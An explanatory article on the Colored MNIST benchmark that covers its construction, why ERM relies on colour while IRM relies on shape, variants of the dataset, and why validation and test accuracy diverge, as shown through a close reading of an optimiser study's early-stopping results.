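# Colored MNIST: spurious correlation, early stopping and model selection

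## What is Colored MNIST and how is it built?

Colored MNIST is a small image-classification benchmark for studying models that learn a pattern that holds in their training data but fails elsewhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They made it from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, by colouring every digit red or green. In the training images, colour predicts the label (the answer the model should give) well. In the test images, each colour usually goes with the opposite label, so a classifier that relies on colour scores highly during training but does worse than chance on the test images.

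Colored MNIST's designers chose how strongly each feature is linked to the label, so users know which feature will carry over to new data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) contrasts this with collections of photographs, where the differences between groups of images arise naturally. Knowing this in advance makes Colored MNIST convenient for examining the common machine learning practice of choosing models by their accuracy on held-out data. Models with higher held-out accuracy usually do better on new data too, but on Colored MNIST the two scores can move in opposite directions.

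### Basic terms

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the training photographs of cows show green pasture and most of those of camels show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

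An environment is a set of examples collected under one set of conditions, such as in one country or one hospital. In Colored MNIST, it is a set of examples generated with one fixed strength of the link between colour and label. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Common practice is to shuffle such data together, which discards this information. The makers of MNIST, for example, shuffled handwriting collected from different writers under different conditions so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

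Ordinary training ignores environments as well. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all the training examples and looks for the model f that minimises the average error

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, n the number of examples and ℓ a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Any feature that lowers this average is useful to ERM, whether or not the feature is stable. The algorithm that carries out the minimisation is a separate choice. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples, with one learning rate for all parameters. Adam is an adaptive optimiser, which means that it rescales each parameter's step by that parameter's recent gradients.

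In Colored MNIST, unlike in most of machine learning, the validation and test sets come from different sources, so accuracy on one may not be a good estimate of accuracy on the other. Validation accuracy, also called in-distribution accuracy, is accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. Test accuracy, also called out-of-distribution accuracy, is accuracy in the environment with reversed colours. Early stopping uses validation accuracy to decide how long to train. The practitioner saves copies of the model (checkpoints) during training and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy instead of the last one. The usual justification is that a network trained past this peak has begun to fit quirks of individual training images, which will not help on new ones. This assumes that the new images resemble the validation images.

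### From a grey digit to a coloured one

Arjovsky and colleagues define two training environments and one test environment. Every image goes through the same four steps, and only the rate in the third step differs between environments.

1. The image gets a preliminary label ỹ from its digit: ỹ = 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and ỹ = 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random draw flips ỹ with probability 0.25. The result is the final label y, which serves for both training and scoring.
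3. A second random draw flips y with probability pₑ to give a colour code z. This colour-flip rate pₑ is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. The digit becomes red if z = 1 and green if z = 0.

The second step, label noise, also applies in the test environment, so even a model that recognises every digit perfectly gets a quarter of the answers wrong. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports 25,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment.

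In the environment with a colour-flip rate of 0.1, a handwritten 7 starts with the preliminary label 1, which has a one in four chance of flipping to 0. If it flips, the correct answer becomes 0, even though the image still plainly shows a 7. The colour depends only on this final label. Nine times in ten the colour code is also 0, which makes the digit green. The model then trains on a green 7 labelled 0, where the shape predicts the wrong label and the colour predicts the right one. In the test environment, the same mislabelled 7 would be red nine times in ten. A model that had learned "red means 1" would then get it wrong, as would a model that relied on the shape.

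Multiplying the two probabilities gives the full range of fates for a 7:

| Final label and colour of a 7 | Colour-flip rate 0.1 | Colour-flip rate 0.2 | Colour-flip rate 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, red | 67.5% | 60% | 7.5% |
| Label 1, green | 7.5% | 15% | 67.5% |
| Label 0, green | 22.5% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Label 0, red | 2.5% | 5% | 22.5% |

The order of the steps matters because the colour comes from the final label, not the digit, and so carries information about the noise that the shape lacks. In the first column, 90% of the mislabelled 7s are green, compared with 10% of the correctly labelled ones. Colour could be tied to the label in other ways, and *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces three variants of the dataset to separate these possibilities. In the anti-causal variant, colour is an effect of the label, as in the original. In the confounded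 variant, a common cause links the two. In the covariate-shift variant, the link comes from selecting which coloured images enter each environment, and the probability of a label given the image is the same in every environment. In the original, that probability changes between environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz identify this change as the difference between Colored MNIST and the other image datasets they use, where the images change but the correct label for a given image probably does not.

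### Why colour beats shape in training

Colour agrees with the final label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues chose these rates so that "any algorithm purely minimizing training error will tend to exploit the color".

The label noise makes this arrangement possible. Without it, the digit's shape would determine the label exactly, and a network that learned shape could in principle reach zero error in all three environments. If ERM then failed at test time, the cause could be a weak network or an unlucky training run. With a quarter of the labels flipped, relying on colour is the correct solution to the ERM problem, so the failure comes from the objective, and a better network or more data of the same kind would not fix it. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky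 and colleagues make the converse point that if some available model has zero error in every environment, aiming for zero training error is a sensible way to look for it.

The two training environments need different colour-flip rates because, if the rates were equal, nothing in the training data would mark colour as the unstable feature. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) tested how large the difference has to be. They held the average rate at 0.2, widened the gap between the environments step by step, and compared ERM with invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method the benchmark was designed for.

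### Invariant risk minimisation and the original results

That method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It searches for a representation Φ of the image, a set of features computed by the network, such that one and the same classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment. Colour does not qualify: given a red digit, the right probability for label 1 is about 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape does, because it gives 75% in both. Finding such a representation exactly is a hard nested optimisation problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues train with an approximation called IRMv1, which minimises

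Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient evaluated at w = 1.

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, Φ now stands for the network's whole output, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient with respect to w measures how much scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. If a network relies on colour, more confident predictions would lower its loss in the 90% environment, while less confident ones would lower it in the 80% environment. No single scale suits both, so the penalty stays above zero. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary accuracy.

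Arjovsky and colleagues trained simple fully connected networks with each method and averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% (±0.2) | 17.1% (±0.6) |
| IRM | 70.8% (±0.9) | 66.9% (±2.5) |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% (±0.2) | 73.0% (±0.4) |

Guessing would score 50%, so a test accuracy of 17.1% means the network consistently applies the wrong rule. ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is slightly above the 85% that colour alone can give in the training environments. The original set-up holds out no images from those environments, so the 87.4% is accuracy on images the network has trained on, and the excess must come from fitting individual labels. Later work added validation data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, for example, samples a validation set from each training environment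 for early stopping.

IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in the training environments and 49.8 points higher in the test environment, but IRM did not completely remove the influence of colour. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output, the curves for the three environments were closer together under IRM than under ERM. They still separated at extreme outputs, where there are few examples to estimate from. The greyscale model is an oracle because removing colour from the images required already knowing that colour was the problem. Its 73.0% accuracy shows that these networks can learn shape almost up to the 75% ceiling that the label noise imposes. Selecting the model with the highest training accuracy would have meant choosing ERM, which had by far the worst test accuracy of the three.

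Experiments by Choe and colleagues support this account of IRM. IRM's test accuracy rose above chance once the two colour-flip rates differed by 0.05, and approached that of a greyscale model (70.6%) as the gap grew. They then kept the colour-flip rates at 0.2 and 0.1 and made the label noise differ between the environments, so that shape became unstable too. With a difference of 0.05 in the noise, IRM still reached 70.4%. When the difference reached 0.1, equal to the difference in the colour-flip rates, accuracy fell to about 50%, and with larger differences it fell further, towards ERM's. IRM seems to rely on whichever feature has the more stable relationship with the label across environments, whether or not that feature is the digit's shape.

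### Other datasets with the same name

Researchers have since changed almost every part of the original setup while keeping the name. The most widely used variant comes from DomainBed, a software testbed in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare training methods on seven datasets. It pools all 70,000 MNIST images, divides them among three environments and colours them red or blue. By default, it trains a small convolutional network with Adam and sets aside 20% of each environment for choosing between models. Each environment takes a turn as the test environment, and the overall score is the average of the three results. Only one of the three tests is the original problem. In the other two, colour correlates with the label in opposite directions in the two training environments. These correlations nearly cancel when the data are pooled, so shape predicts the label better than colour does. ERM's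 overall score of 52.0% is thus the average of 72.7% and 73.2% on these two tests and 10.0% on the original problem.

Other variants change the classes. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses only the digits 1 and 8. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) separates even digits from odd ones and colours either the digit or the background. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses five classes and five colours. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses ten classes, and each digit has its own colour.

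The descriptions of both multi-class datasets mention no label flipping. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), which compares optimisers, doesn't mention it either. It keeps the original two classes and colours the background to match the label in 99% of training images. Without label flipping, shape predicts the label 100% of the time, so colour at 99% is a slightly worse guide even in training. A network may still prefer colour because it is easier to learn, but ERM no longer favours colour once the network has learned both.

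Three other papers keep the 25% label noise but change the validation set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses 30,000 training images in which colour matches the label 80% of the time, 10,000 validation images in which each class is half red and half green, and 20,000 test images in which colour matches the label 10% of the time. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same version. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also balances the colours in the validation set and reverses the link between colour and label in the test set, but uses training sets in which colour matches the label 80%, 90% or 95% of the time.

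| Dataset as used by | Classes | Colour and label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 0–4 against 5–9 | Colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of training images and 10% of test images; 25% noise |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (DomainBed) | 0–4 against 5–9 | Three environments take turns as the test set; validation images share the training colours; 25% noise |
| *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* | 1 against 8 | Green and red, linked to the class |
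| *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* | Five classes | 99.5% match in training, no link in validation or test; no noise described |
| *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* | Ten digits | One colour per digit; no noise described |
| *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* | 0–4 against 5–9 | 99% match in training, colour on the background; no noise described |
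| Jo and colleagues | 0–4 against 5–9 | 80% match in training, 50% in validation, 10% at test; 25% noise |

Even descriptions of the same dataset sometimes differ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 in their dataset description but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in their result tables. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) follows the original recipe but reports 30,000 images per training environment instead of 25,000. Choe and colleagues define pₑ in their written recipe as the probability that colour matches the label, but their experiments treat it as the probability of a mismatch. Jo and colleagues print a red-to-green ratio of 0:1 for one class of test images, almost certainly a typo for 9:1.

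Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, which is easy to overlook because the numbers fall in similar ranges. For example, the 72.5% that Jo and colleagues report for their own method can't be compared directly with the 66.9% that IRM reached in 2019. Their figure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and colour, whereas IRM's is an average over the test environment. They also used a much larger network, a ResNet-50, and validation images annotated with both label and colour, which IRM did not have. ERM's published scores also vary widely, and include 17.1% in the original, 52.0% in DomainBed, and 3.4% (worst group) or 12.9% (average) in the version with balanced validation colours.

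For early stopping, the colours of the validation images matter more than any of these differences. On a colour-balanced validation set, a model that relies on colour does no better than chance, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy favours models that use shape. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* uses worst-group accuracy on such a set to choose both the settings and the stopping point. Validation and test accuracy conflict when the validation images share the colours of the training images, as they do in DomainBed and wherever a practitioner holds back part of the training data.

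## Why does a higher validation score go with a lower test score?

Models with higher validation accuracy usually have higher test accuracy too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because, when many models are plotted by the two accuracies, the points fall close to a rising straight line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, note that the pattern holds across many models, datasets and training settings, and look for conditions that break it. Colored MNIST is designed to break it, and the probabilities used to generate the dataset are enough to show why it does.

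The calculation below is an illustration that uses simple rules in place of trained networks. It assumes that the two labels are equally common and that a rule based on shape identifies every digit correctly.

### Four rules and their scores

The two training environments are the same size, so pooling them gives a mean colour-flip rate of (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. Validation images held out from both environments have the same mean rate.

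The colour rule answers 1 for red and 0 for green, which matches the final label for 85% of validation images and 10% of test images. The shape rule answers with the digit's preliminary label, so label noise limits its accuracy to 75% on every set. The reversed-colour rule gives the opposite answer to the colour rule, and the coin toss ignores the image. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical colour-neutral set with a colour-flip rate of 0.5, where colour carries no information about the label.

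| Rule | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on colour-neutral data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 10% | 50% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed colour | 15% | 90% | 50% |

The best and worst rules on the validation images swap places on the test images. This reversal comes from the rules that use colour. It is not complete, since shape predicts better than chance on both sets.

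The table also shows that a very high test score doesn't imply good digit recognition. The reversed-colour rule scores 90% on the test images, 15 points above the 75% ceiling for shape, but it ignores the digit and so scores only 50% on colour-neutral data. A practitioner who hadn't seen the test environment would have no reason to choose this rule.

Published scores come close to these idealised ones. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) compares a new training method with fourteen older ones on the DomainBed version of the dataset, choosing every model by validation accuracy. In the environment with reversed colours, the older methods, including ERM and IRM, score between 9.8% and 10.5%, almost exactly what the colour rule would score. The new method reaches 76.0% (±0.7), about the highest score expected from using shape alone.

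### When shape and colour disagree

The colour rule and the shape rule give the same answer for most training images, so the choice between them depends on the images where they disagree. Label noise and colour flips are independent random draws, so multiplying their probabilities gives the share of images in each category:

| Which rule is right | Training environments, pooled | Test environment |
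|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% |
| Only colour | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% |
| Only shape | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% | 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% | 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5% |

Shape and colour indicate different labels on 21.25% + 11.25% = 32.5% of training images. Colour is right in 21.25 / 32.5 = 65.4% of these cases, so predicting from colour is more accurate than predicting from shape. When both indicate the same label, that label is right 94.4% of the time. The most accurate rule for the training environments therefore always follows colour and ignores shape, and no model's expected accuracy on new images from those environments can exceed 85%.

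Colour predicts the label better than shape even within each environment. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right 75% of the time in the environment with a colour-flip rate of 0.1 and 57% of the time in the one with a rate of 0.2.

A perfect learner with unlimited training data would therefore settle on the colour rule and score 10% in the test environment. Shape and colour disagree on 70% of test images, and colour is right on fewer than 4% of those. Even when they agree, they are right only a quarter of the time, because colour is so often wrong. The best policy at test time is to predict the opposite of what colour indicates on every image, which gives 67.5% + 22.5% = 90%. No model can score higher in the test environment, however well it reads digits.

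Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analyse the same problem in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They calculate the predictor that minimises the average squared error over the two training environments. On a scale from −1 to 1, its output is 0.8889 when shape and colour both indicate the positive label, and 0.3077 towards the label indicated by colour when they disagree. These outputs correspond to the probabilities of 94.4% and 65.4% above.

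The two outputs show that shape affects the predictor's confidence but never its answer. Training minimises a loss that depends on confidence, so learning shape can lower the loss even while all the network's decisions still follow colour. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified two-layer network in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023). ERM learns both features at once, but if colour predicts the label better on average, the colour feature grows more than the shape feature at every training step.

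A model that has learned both colour and shape may need only a small change to switch from following colour to following shape. Independent pieces of evidence can be combined by adding their log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Colour contributes ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 and shape contributes ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, so colour determines the prediction when the two disagree. If the weight of colour fell to just below 1.10 and the weight of shape stayed the same, shape would determine it instead. Validation accuracy would fall from 85% to 75%, and test accuracy would rise from 10% to 75%. A real network does not weigh colour and shape identically in every image, so its accuracy would change more gradually.

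### Rules that use only colour

Test accuracy can also rise without any use of shape. A rule that sees only the colour can follow it on some images and contradict it on others. If it follows colour on a randomly chosen share q of the images, its validation accuracy V and test accuracy T are

V = 0.85q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.70q

T = 0.10q + 0.90(1 − q) = 0.90 − 0.80q.

Eliminating q gives

T = 0.90 − (8/7)(V − 0.15).

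This is a straight line from the colour rule at (85, 10) to the reversed-colour rule at (15, 90). A coin toss and rules that always give the same answer are both at (50, 50). Every rule that uses colour alone lies on the line, and each validation point lost along it adds 8/7, or about 1.14, test points. For example, if a model starts from the colour rule and adds random errors until its validation accuracy falls to 80%, its test accuracy rises from 10% to 15.7%. The model has learned nothing about digits and only applies less consistently a rule that is usually wrong at test time.

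To gain more test points for each validation point lost, a change to the colour rule must use information about shape. Following shape instead of colour whenever the two disagree lowers the validation score by 10 points and raises the test score by 65, a gain of 6.5 test points for each validation point lost. No other change to the colour rule has a higher ratio. Going from the shape rule to the reversed-colour rule lowers the validation score by another 60 points and raises the test score by only 15.

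The two accuracies together also determine how the model would do on colour-neutral data. Mixing eight parts of pooled training data with seven parts of test data gives a colour-flip rate of (8 × 0.15 + 7 × 0.90) / 15 = 0.5. A fixed model's accuracy on the mixture is the weighted average of its accuracies on the parts:

N = (8V + 7T) / 15.

N is 50% for every rule on the colour-only line. A higher N means the model gets some correct information from shape, and the shape rule reaches the maximum of 75%. We can use the formula to check whether a rise in test accuracy reflects better use of shape, without creating a new dataset.

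An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the difference. Their method, Feature Augmented Training, trains a network in rounds. After each round it separates the images the network classified correctly from those it got wrong, and the next round uses the errors to push the network towards features it has missed. They report these results on the original colour-flip rates, to which the last column applies the formula:

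| Round | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Implied colour-neutral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.08% | 11.08% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 71.87% | 70.64% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 84.93% | 10.07% | 50.0% |

After the first round, the network is almost indistinguishable from the colour rule. In the second round, it loses 13.2 points of training accuracy and gains 59.6 points of test accuracy. A network using only colour would have gained 15.1 points for the same drop in training accuracy. The third round undoes the improvement, but choosing between the last two rounds by training accuracy would favour the third.

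These are accuracies on training images, but the formula needs validation accuracy. The difference matters little for a network that scores almost exactly what colour allows. It matters more for the ERM networks of Arjovsky and colleagues, whose training accuracy of 87.4% includes some fitting of individual labels. The formula for the rate of exchange implies that raising test accuracy from 10% to their 17.1% lowers validation accuracy by at least 1.1 points. Their validation accuracy was therefore at most 83.9%, and the fitting accounts for at least 3.5 points of their training accuracy.

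### When the conflict disappears

Validation accuracy favours colour over shape only if colour predicts the label better than shape does in training. The colour rule's validation accuracy is one minus the mean colour-flip rate, and the shape rule's is one minus the rate of label noise. When both rates are below 0.5, the colour rule scores higher if the label noise is greater than the mean colour-flip rate. In the original dataset, the label noise is 0.25 and the mean colour-flip rate is 0.15. The colour rule then does worse than the shape rule on the test set if the test environment's colour-flip rate is above the label noise, and in the original dataset it is 0.9.

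*Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) gives the matching thresholds for 25% label noise. Colour is a stronger signal than shape if its flip rate is below 0.25 or above 0.75, although above 0.75 the colour rule must be reversed. Between the two thresholds, shape is the stronger signal.

Changing the rates can therefore remove the conflict. Suppose the label noise is 10%, the two training environments have colour-flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25 (mean 0.225), and the test rate stays at 0.9.

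| Rule | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 77.5% | 10% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed colour | 22.5% | 90% |

When shape and colour disagree in training, shape is now right 72.3% of the time. The shape rule has the highest validation accuracy, so a search for the highest possible validation accuracy would now lead to it, and no rule beats its 90% test accuracy. Among rules that use only colour, however, test accuracy still falls linearly as validation accuracy rises, so two models that both rely on colour could still rank in opposite orders on the two datasets.

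Chen and colleagues trained networks on a variant with exactly these rates, which they call ColoredMNIST-01. ERM's test accuracy was 73.06%, up from 17.14% on the original dataset. The condition predicts an increase, but ERM still fell well short of the 90% ceiling and the 86.55% that their oracle model reached. If the network always gave the shared answer when shape and colour agreed, 73% accuracy would mean that it followed colour in about a fifth of the cases where they disagreed. Some of these may be misread digits, but the gap to the oracle suggests that colour still had too much influence. The condition identifies the best rule in training, but a real network may not learn that rule.

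The condition also applies only to accuracy, not to loss. Kamath and colleagues use the same rates as a counterexample in their two-bit model. ERM and a shape-only predictor give identical answers there, so they are equally accurate, but ERM is more confident when colour supports shape and less confident when it doesn't. This lowers ERM's squared loss in the training environments to 0.15 and 0.16, against 0.18 for the shape-only predictor. In the test environment, ERM's loss rises to 0.28 while the shape-only predictor's stays at 0.18. Someone choosing between them by validation loss would still pick ERM, which has the higher test loss.

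The condition also explains ERM's much better scores on DomainBed's other two tests. The training data for those tests have mean colour-flip rates of 0.55 and 0.5, both between the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75.

For all three tests, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim plot their method's error in the training environments against its error in the held-out one, for many checkpoints. On the two tests where shape is the better guide, the two errors are nearly equal. When the environment with reversed colours is held out, the points are far more scattered, and many checkpoints with an error of about 35–42% in the training environments have a test error of 22–30%. A model that uses only shape has the same expected error in every environment, so these checkpoints must contradict colour more than they follow it. Their test error is low partly because the colours are reversed at test, which is also why the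 reversed-colour rule succeeds there.

Sanyal and colleagues vary the label noise instead. On their version of Colored MNIST, validation and test accuracy rise together when there is little noise and move in opposite directions when there is a lot. This fits the arithmetic, since noise makes shape less predictive of the training labels. But the experiment doesn't test the condition cleanly, because they trained every network until it fitted all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and they attribute the change to this memorisation combined with irrelevant or spurious features. Their test set also differs from the original, with no label noise and a weaker link between colour and label than in training.

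Few other benchmarks have a shift strong enough to make test accuracy fall as validation accuracy rises. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a change of environment exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audited still display accuracy on the line, which suggests that relying on spurious features does not lower test accuracy on them as it does on Colored MNIST.

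## What happened when training went on past the early-stopping point?

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared networks at the early-stopping point with the same kind of networks at the end of training. On Colored MNIST, the extra training lowered validation accuracy and raised test accuracy with Adam, but changed neither with SGD.

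This result comes from two short appendices to a much larger 2023 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Naganuma and colleagues trained over 20,000 models on ten image and text datasets, mainly to test whether the choice of optimiser affects accuracy on data unlike the training data. They concluded that SGD and its close relatives usually do better than adaptive optimisers. Colored MNIST showed the opposite pattern, and they tried to find out why in the appendices.

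### The optimisers, the network and the search

The study covers five optimisers. Three are non-adaptive, with updates of the form

v ← γv + η∇ℓ(θ), θ ← θ − v,

where θ stands for the network's parameters, ∇ℓ(θ) for the gradient of the loss on the current batch, η for the learning rate and γ for the share of the previous step that carries over. Plain SGD sets γ to zero. Momentum SGD uses a positive γ, which smooths the path over many batches. Nesterov momentum does the same but measures the gradient slightly ahead, where the carried-over step would lead. The other two, RMSProp and Adam, are adaptive. They divide each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move at a fair pace.

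For Colored MNIST, Naganuma and colleagues used DomainBed's version of the dataset, its small four-layer convolutional network and its 20% validation split, with the reversed colours as the only test environment. They ran both ERM and IRM for 5,000 steps per run, with a batch size of 128, 512 or 2,048. Runs with the largest batch therefore made 16 times as many passes through the training images as runs with the smallest, so the amount of training completed by the final step depended on the batch size.

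They chose the learning rate and other settings by Bayesian optimisation. Here, the method fitted a statistical model of how the settings affect validation accuracy, tried the settings that looked most likely to improve it, and updated the model with each result. On most datasets this leads to good models, but on Colored MNIST it favours networks that use the colour rule. Any network that did well at test time came from a trial that the search would have treated as a poor result. The paper lists 342 trials for Momentum SGD on this dataset and 200 for each of the other four optimisers.

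There is some doubt about the label noise. Naganuma and colleagues describe the dataset as having 15% noise, and they repeat the figure in a footnote, adding that even the best model can therefore reach only 85%. But their code is a modified version of DomainBed's, which uses 25%, and their results fit 25% better. With 15% noise, the colour rule and the shape rule would both score 85% on the validation images, so choosing by validation accuracy would not favour colour. However, the models with the best validation accuracy scored about 10% at test with all five optimisers, as the colour rule would. The calculations below assume 25%.

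### Early stopping against the last epoch

Naganuma and colleagues had a specific worry when they looked at early stopping. Adaptive optimisers often reduce the training loss faster, so a fixed number of steps might leave them further into overfitting than SGD. If so, stopping each run at its own best moment would make the comparison fairer. They measured the effect as

difference = (mean accuracy at early stopping) − (mean accuracy at the last epoch),

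once for validation accuracy and once for test accuracy. A positive difference means that the extra training did harm, and a negative one means that it helped. For example, if a network went from 85% to 80% on the validation images and from 10% to 16% on the test images, its differences would be +5 for validation and −6 for test.

With Adam on Colored MNIST, the validation difference was positive and the test difference negative. With SGD, Naganuma and colleagues report no difference. The results had the same signs under ERM and IRM. Scatter plots show the validation difference against the test difference, with each point coloured by stopping epoch. The text gives no average size for either difference, so it is hard to judge whether the extra training changed the results by a fraction of a point or tens of points.

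The validation half of the result is weaker evidence than it looks. If early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, the last checkpoint can at best equal it. The validation difference then can't be negative, whatever the dataset or optimiser, so its sign isn't informative. Naganuma and colleagues don't state their stopping rule. Some rules halt training after a set number of checkpoints without improvement. Under these rules, validation accuracy could later rise above its value at the early-stopping checkpoint, which would make the difference negative.

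The negative test difference is more informative, but on this dataset it could arise without any lasting change. Suppose a network uses only colour, and its validation accuracy fluctuates between 84% and 82% with no trend, while its test accuracy moves in the opposite direction, between 11.1% and 13.4%. Early stopping always picks a checkpoint with 84% and 11.1%, whereas the last checkpoint is equally likely to be either kind. On average, the differences would be +1 for validation and −1.1 for test, the same signs as with Adam. SGD would show almost no difference if its accuracy fluctuated less. Evidence that longer training raises test accuracy would have to show the accuracy climbing over time.

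The formula averages over one set of trials at early stopping and another at the last epoch, with a separate symbol for the size of each, so it is also unclear whether the two sets contain the same runs. If they differ, part of the result could reflect which runs were in each set rather than how runs changed. The plots contain many points with different stopping epochs, so each point is probably one run compared with itself, but the formula as written would give a single number for each optimiser.

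Under IRM, the penalty could also explain the same signs, since it pushes the network away from colour. Naganuma and colleagues also varied the number of iterations over which the penalty took effect, from 1 to 10,000. If the penalty took effect late, early stopping could select a checkpoint from before it had reduced the network's reliance on colour. The ERM result is therefore clearer evidence about training time, although SGD showed no change under IRM, which suggests that a late penalty alone was not enough to produce one.

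### The learning curves

In a second appendix, Naganuma and colleagues plotted training, validation and test accuracy throughout ERM training, averaged over 14 runs of each optimiser. With Adam, training accuracy kept rising, and they report it as 100% in the main text. No rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% on average, so these networks must have fitted individual labels, including the flipped ones. Meanwhile, test accuracy gradually improved. The SGD curves showed neither the overfitting nor the improvement. Naganuma and colleagues conclude that overfitting raised Adam's test accuracy, but that explanation needs separate examination.

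A gradual rise is harder to attribute to fluctuation than a difference between two checkpoints. But how strong this evidence is depends on how the 14 runs were chosen, and the paper gives two accounts. In the text, they are the runs with the highest test accuracy, while in the captions they are checkpoints with the highest training accuracy. If the text is right, the selection partly guarantees the rise. Networks trained on Colored MNIST tend to learn colour and score poorly at test, so a run with unusually high test accuracy has probably improved during training, and averaging 14 such runs gives a rising curve even if most runs stayed flat. If the captions are right, the curves describe the networks that fitted their training labels most closely. That would be a fairer sample for studying memorisation, but still not a typical one, since 14 runs are 7% of Adam's 200 trials.

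The two appendices also differ on what happens to validation accuracy. Next to the learning curves, Naganuma and colleagues write that it "keeps unchanged" as training accuracy rises. In the early-stopping appendix, they write that further training decreases it, and describe the two findings as consistent. The findings could be consistent if the decrease is small. If the network was switching from colour to shape, test accuracy would rise 6.5 points for every point that validation accuracy fell. A rise from 10% to 16.5% at test would then come with a one-point drop in validation accuracy, which is easy to miss on a graph.

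The same rise in test accuracy can come with or without better use of shape, so it matters whether validation accuracy stayed level. Suppose two Adam runs both rise from 10% to 26% at test, but one ends with a validation accuracy of 82% and the other with 71%. Their colour-neutral accuracies would be 55.9% and 50%, so only the first would have improved at reading digits. To tell which case applies, we would need exact accuracies at the stopping point and at the last epoch, but Naganuma and colleagues give them only as curves and points.

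### Test accuracy after the full training budget

The paper's tables give test accuracy after the fixed training budget, not the change since early stopping. Naganuma and colleagues ranked the models by validation accuracy (training-domain validation) and, separately, by test accuracy (oracle selection). They also averaged the results of the models in the highest of ten bins of validation accuracy. The figures below are for ERM with the small convolutional network.

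| Optimiser | Best model, oracle | Ten best, oracle | Highest validation bin | Ten best by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 34.0% | 14.6% (±0.07) | 10.9% (±1.6) | 10.4% (±0.3) |
| Momentum SGD | 34.2% | 29.8% (±1.8) | 12.9% (±4.7) | 10.0% (±0.07) |
| Nesterov | 40.6% | 28.9% (±2.0) | 10.4% (±2.5) | 10.1% (±0.4) |
| RMSProp | 89.3% | 52.8% (±6.2) | 22.8% (±6.5) | 9.8% (±0.2) |
| Adam | 73.9% | 52.4% (±6.9) | 16.1% (±8.0) | 10.1% (±0.4) |

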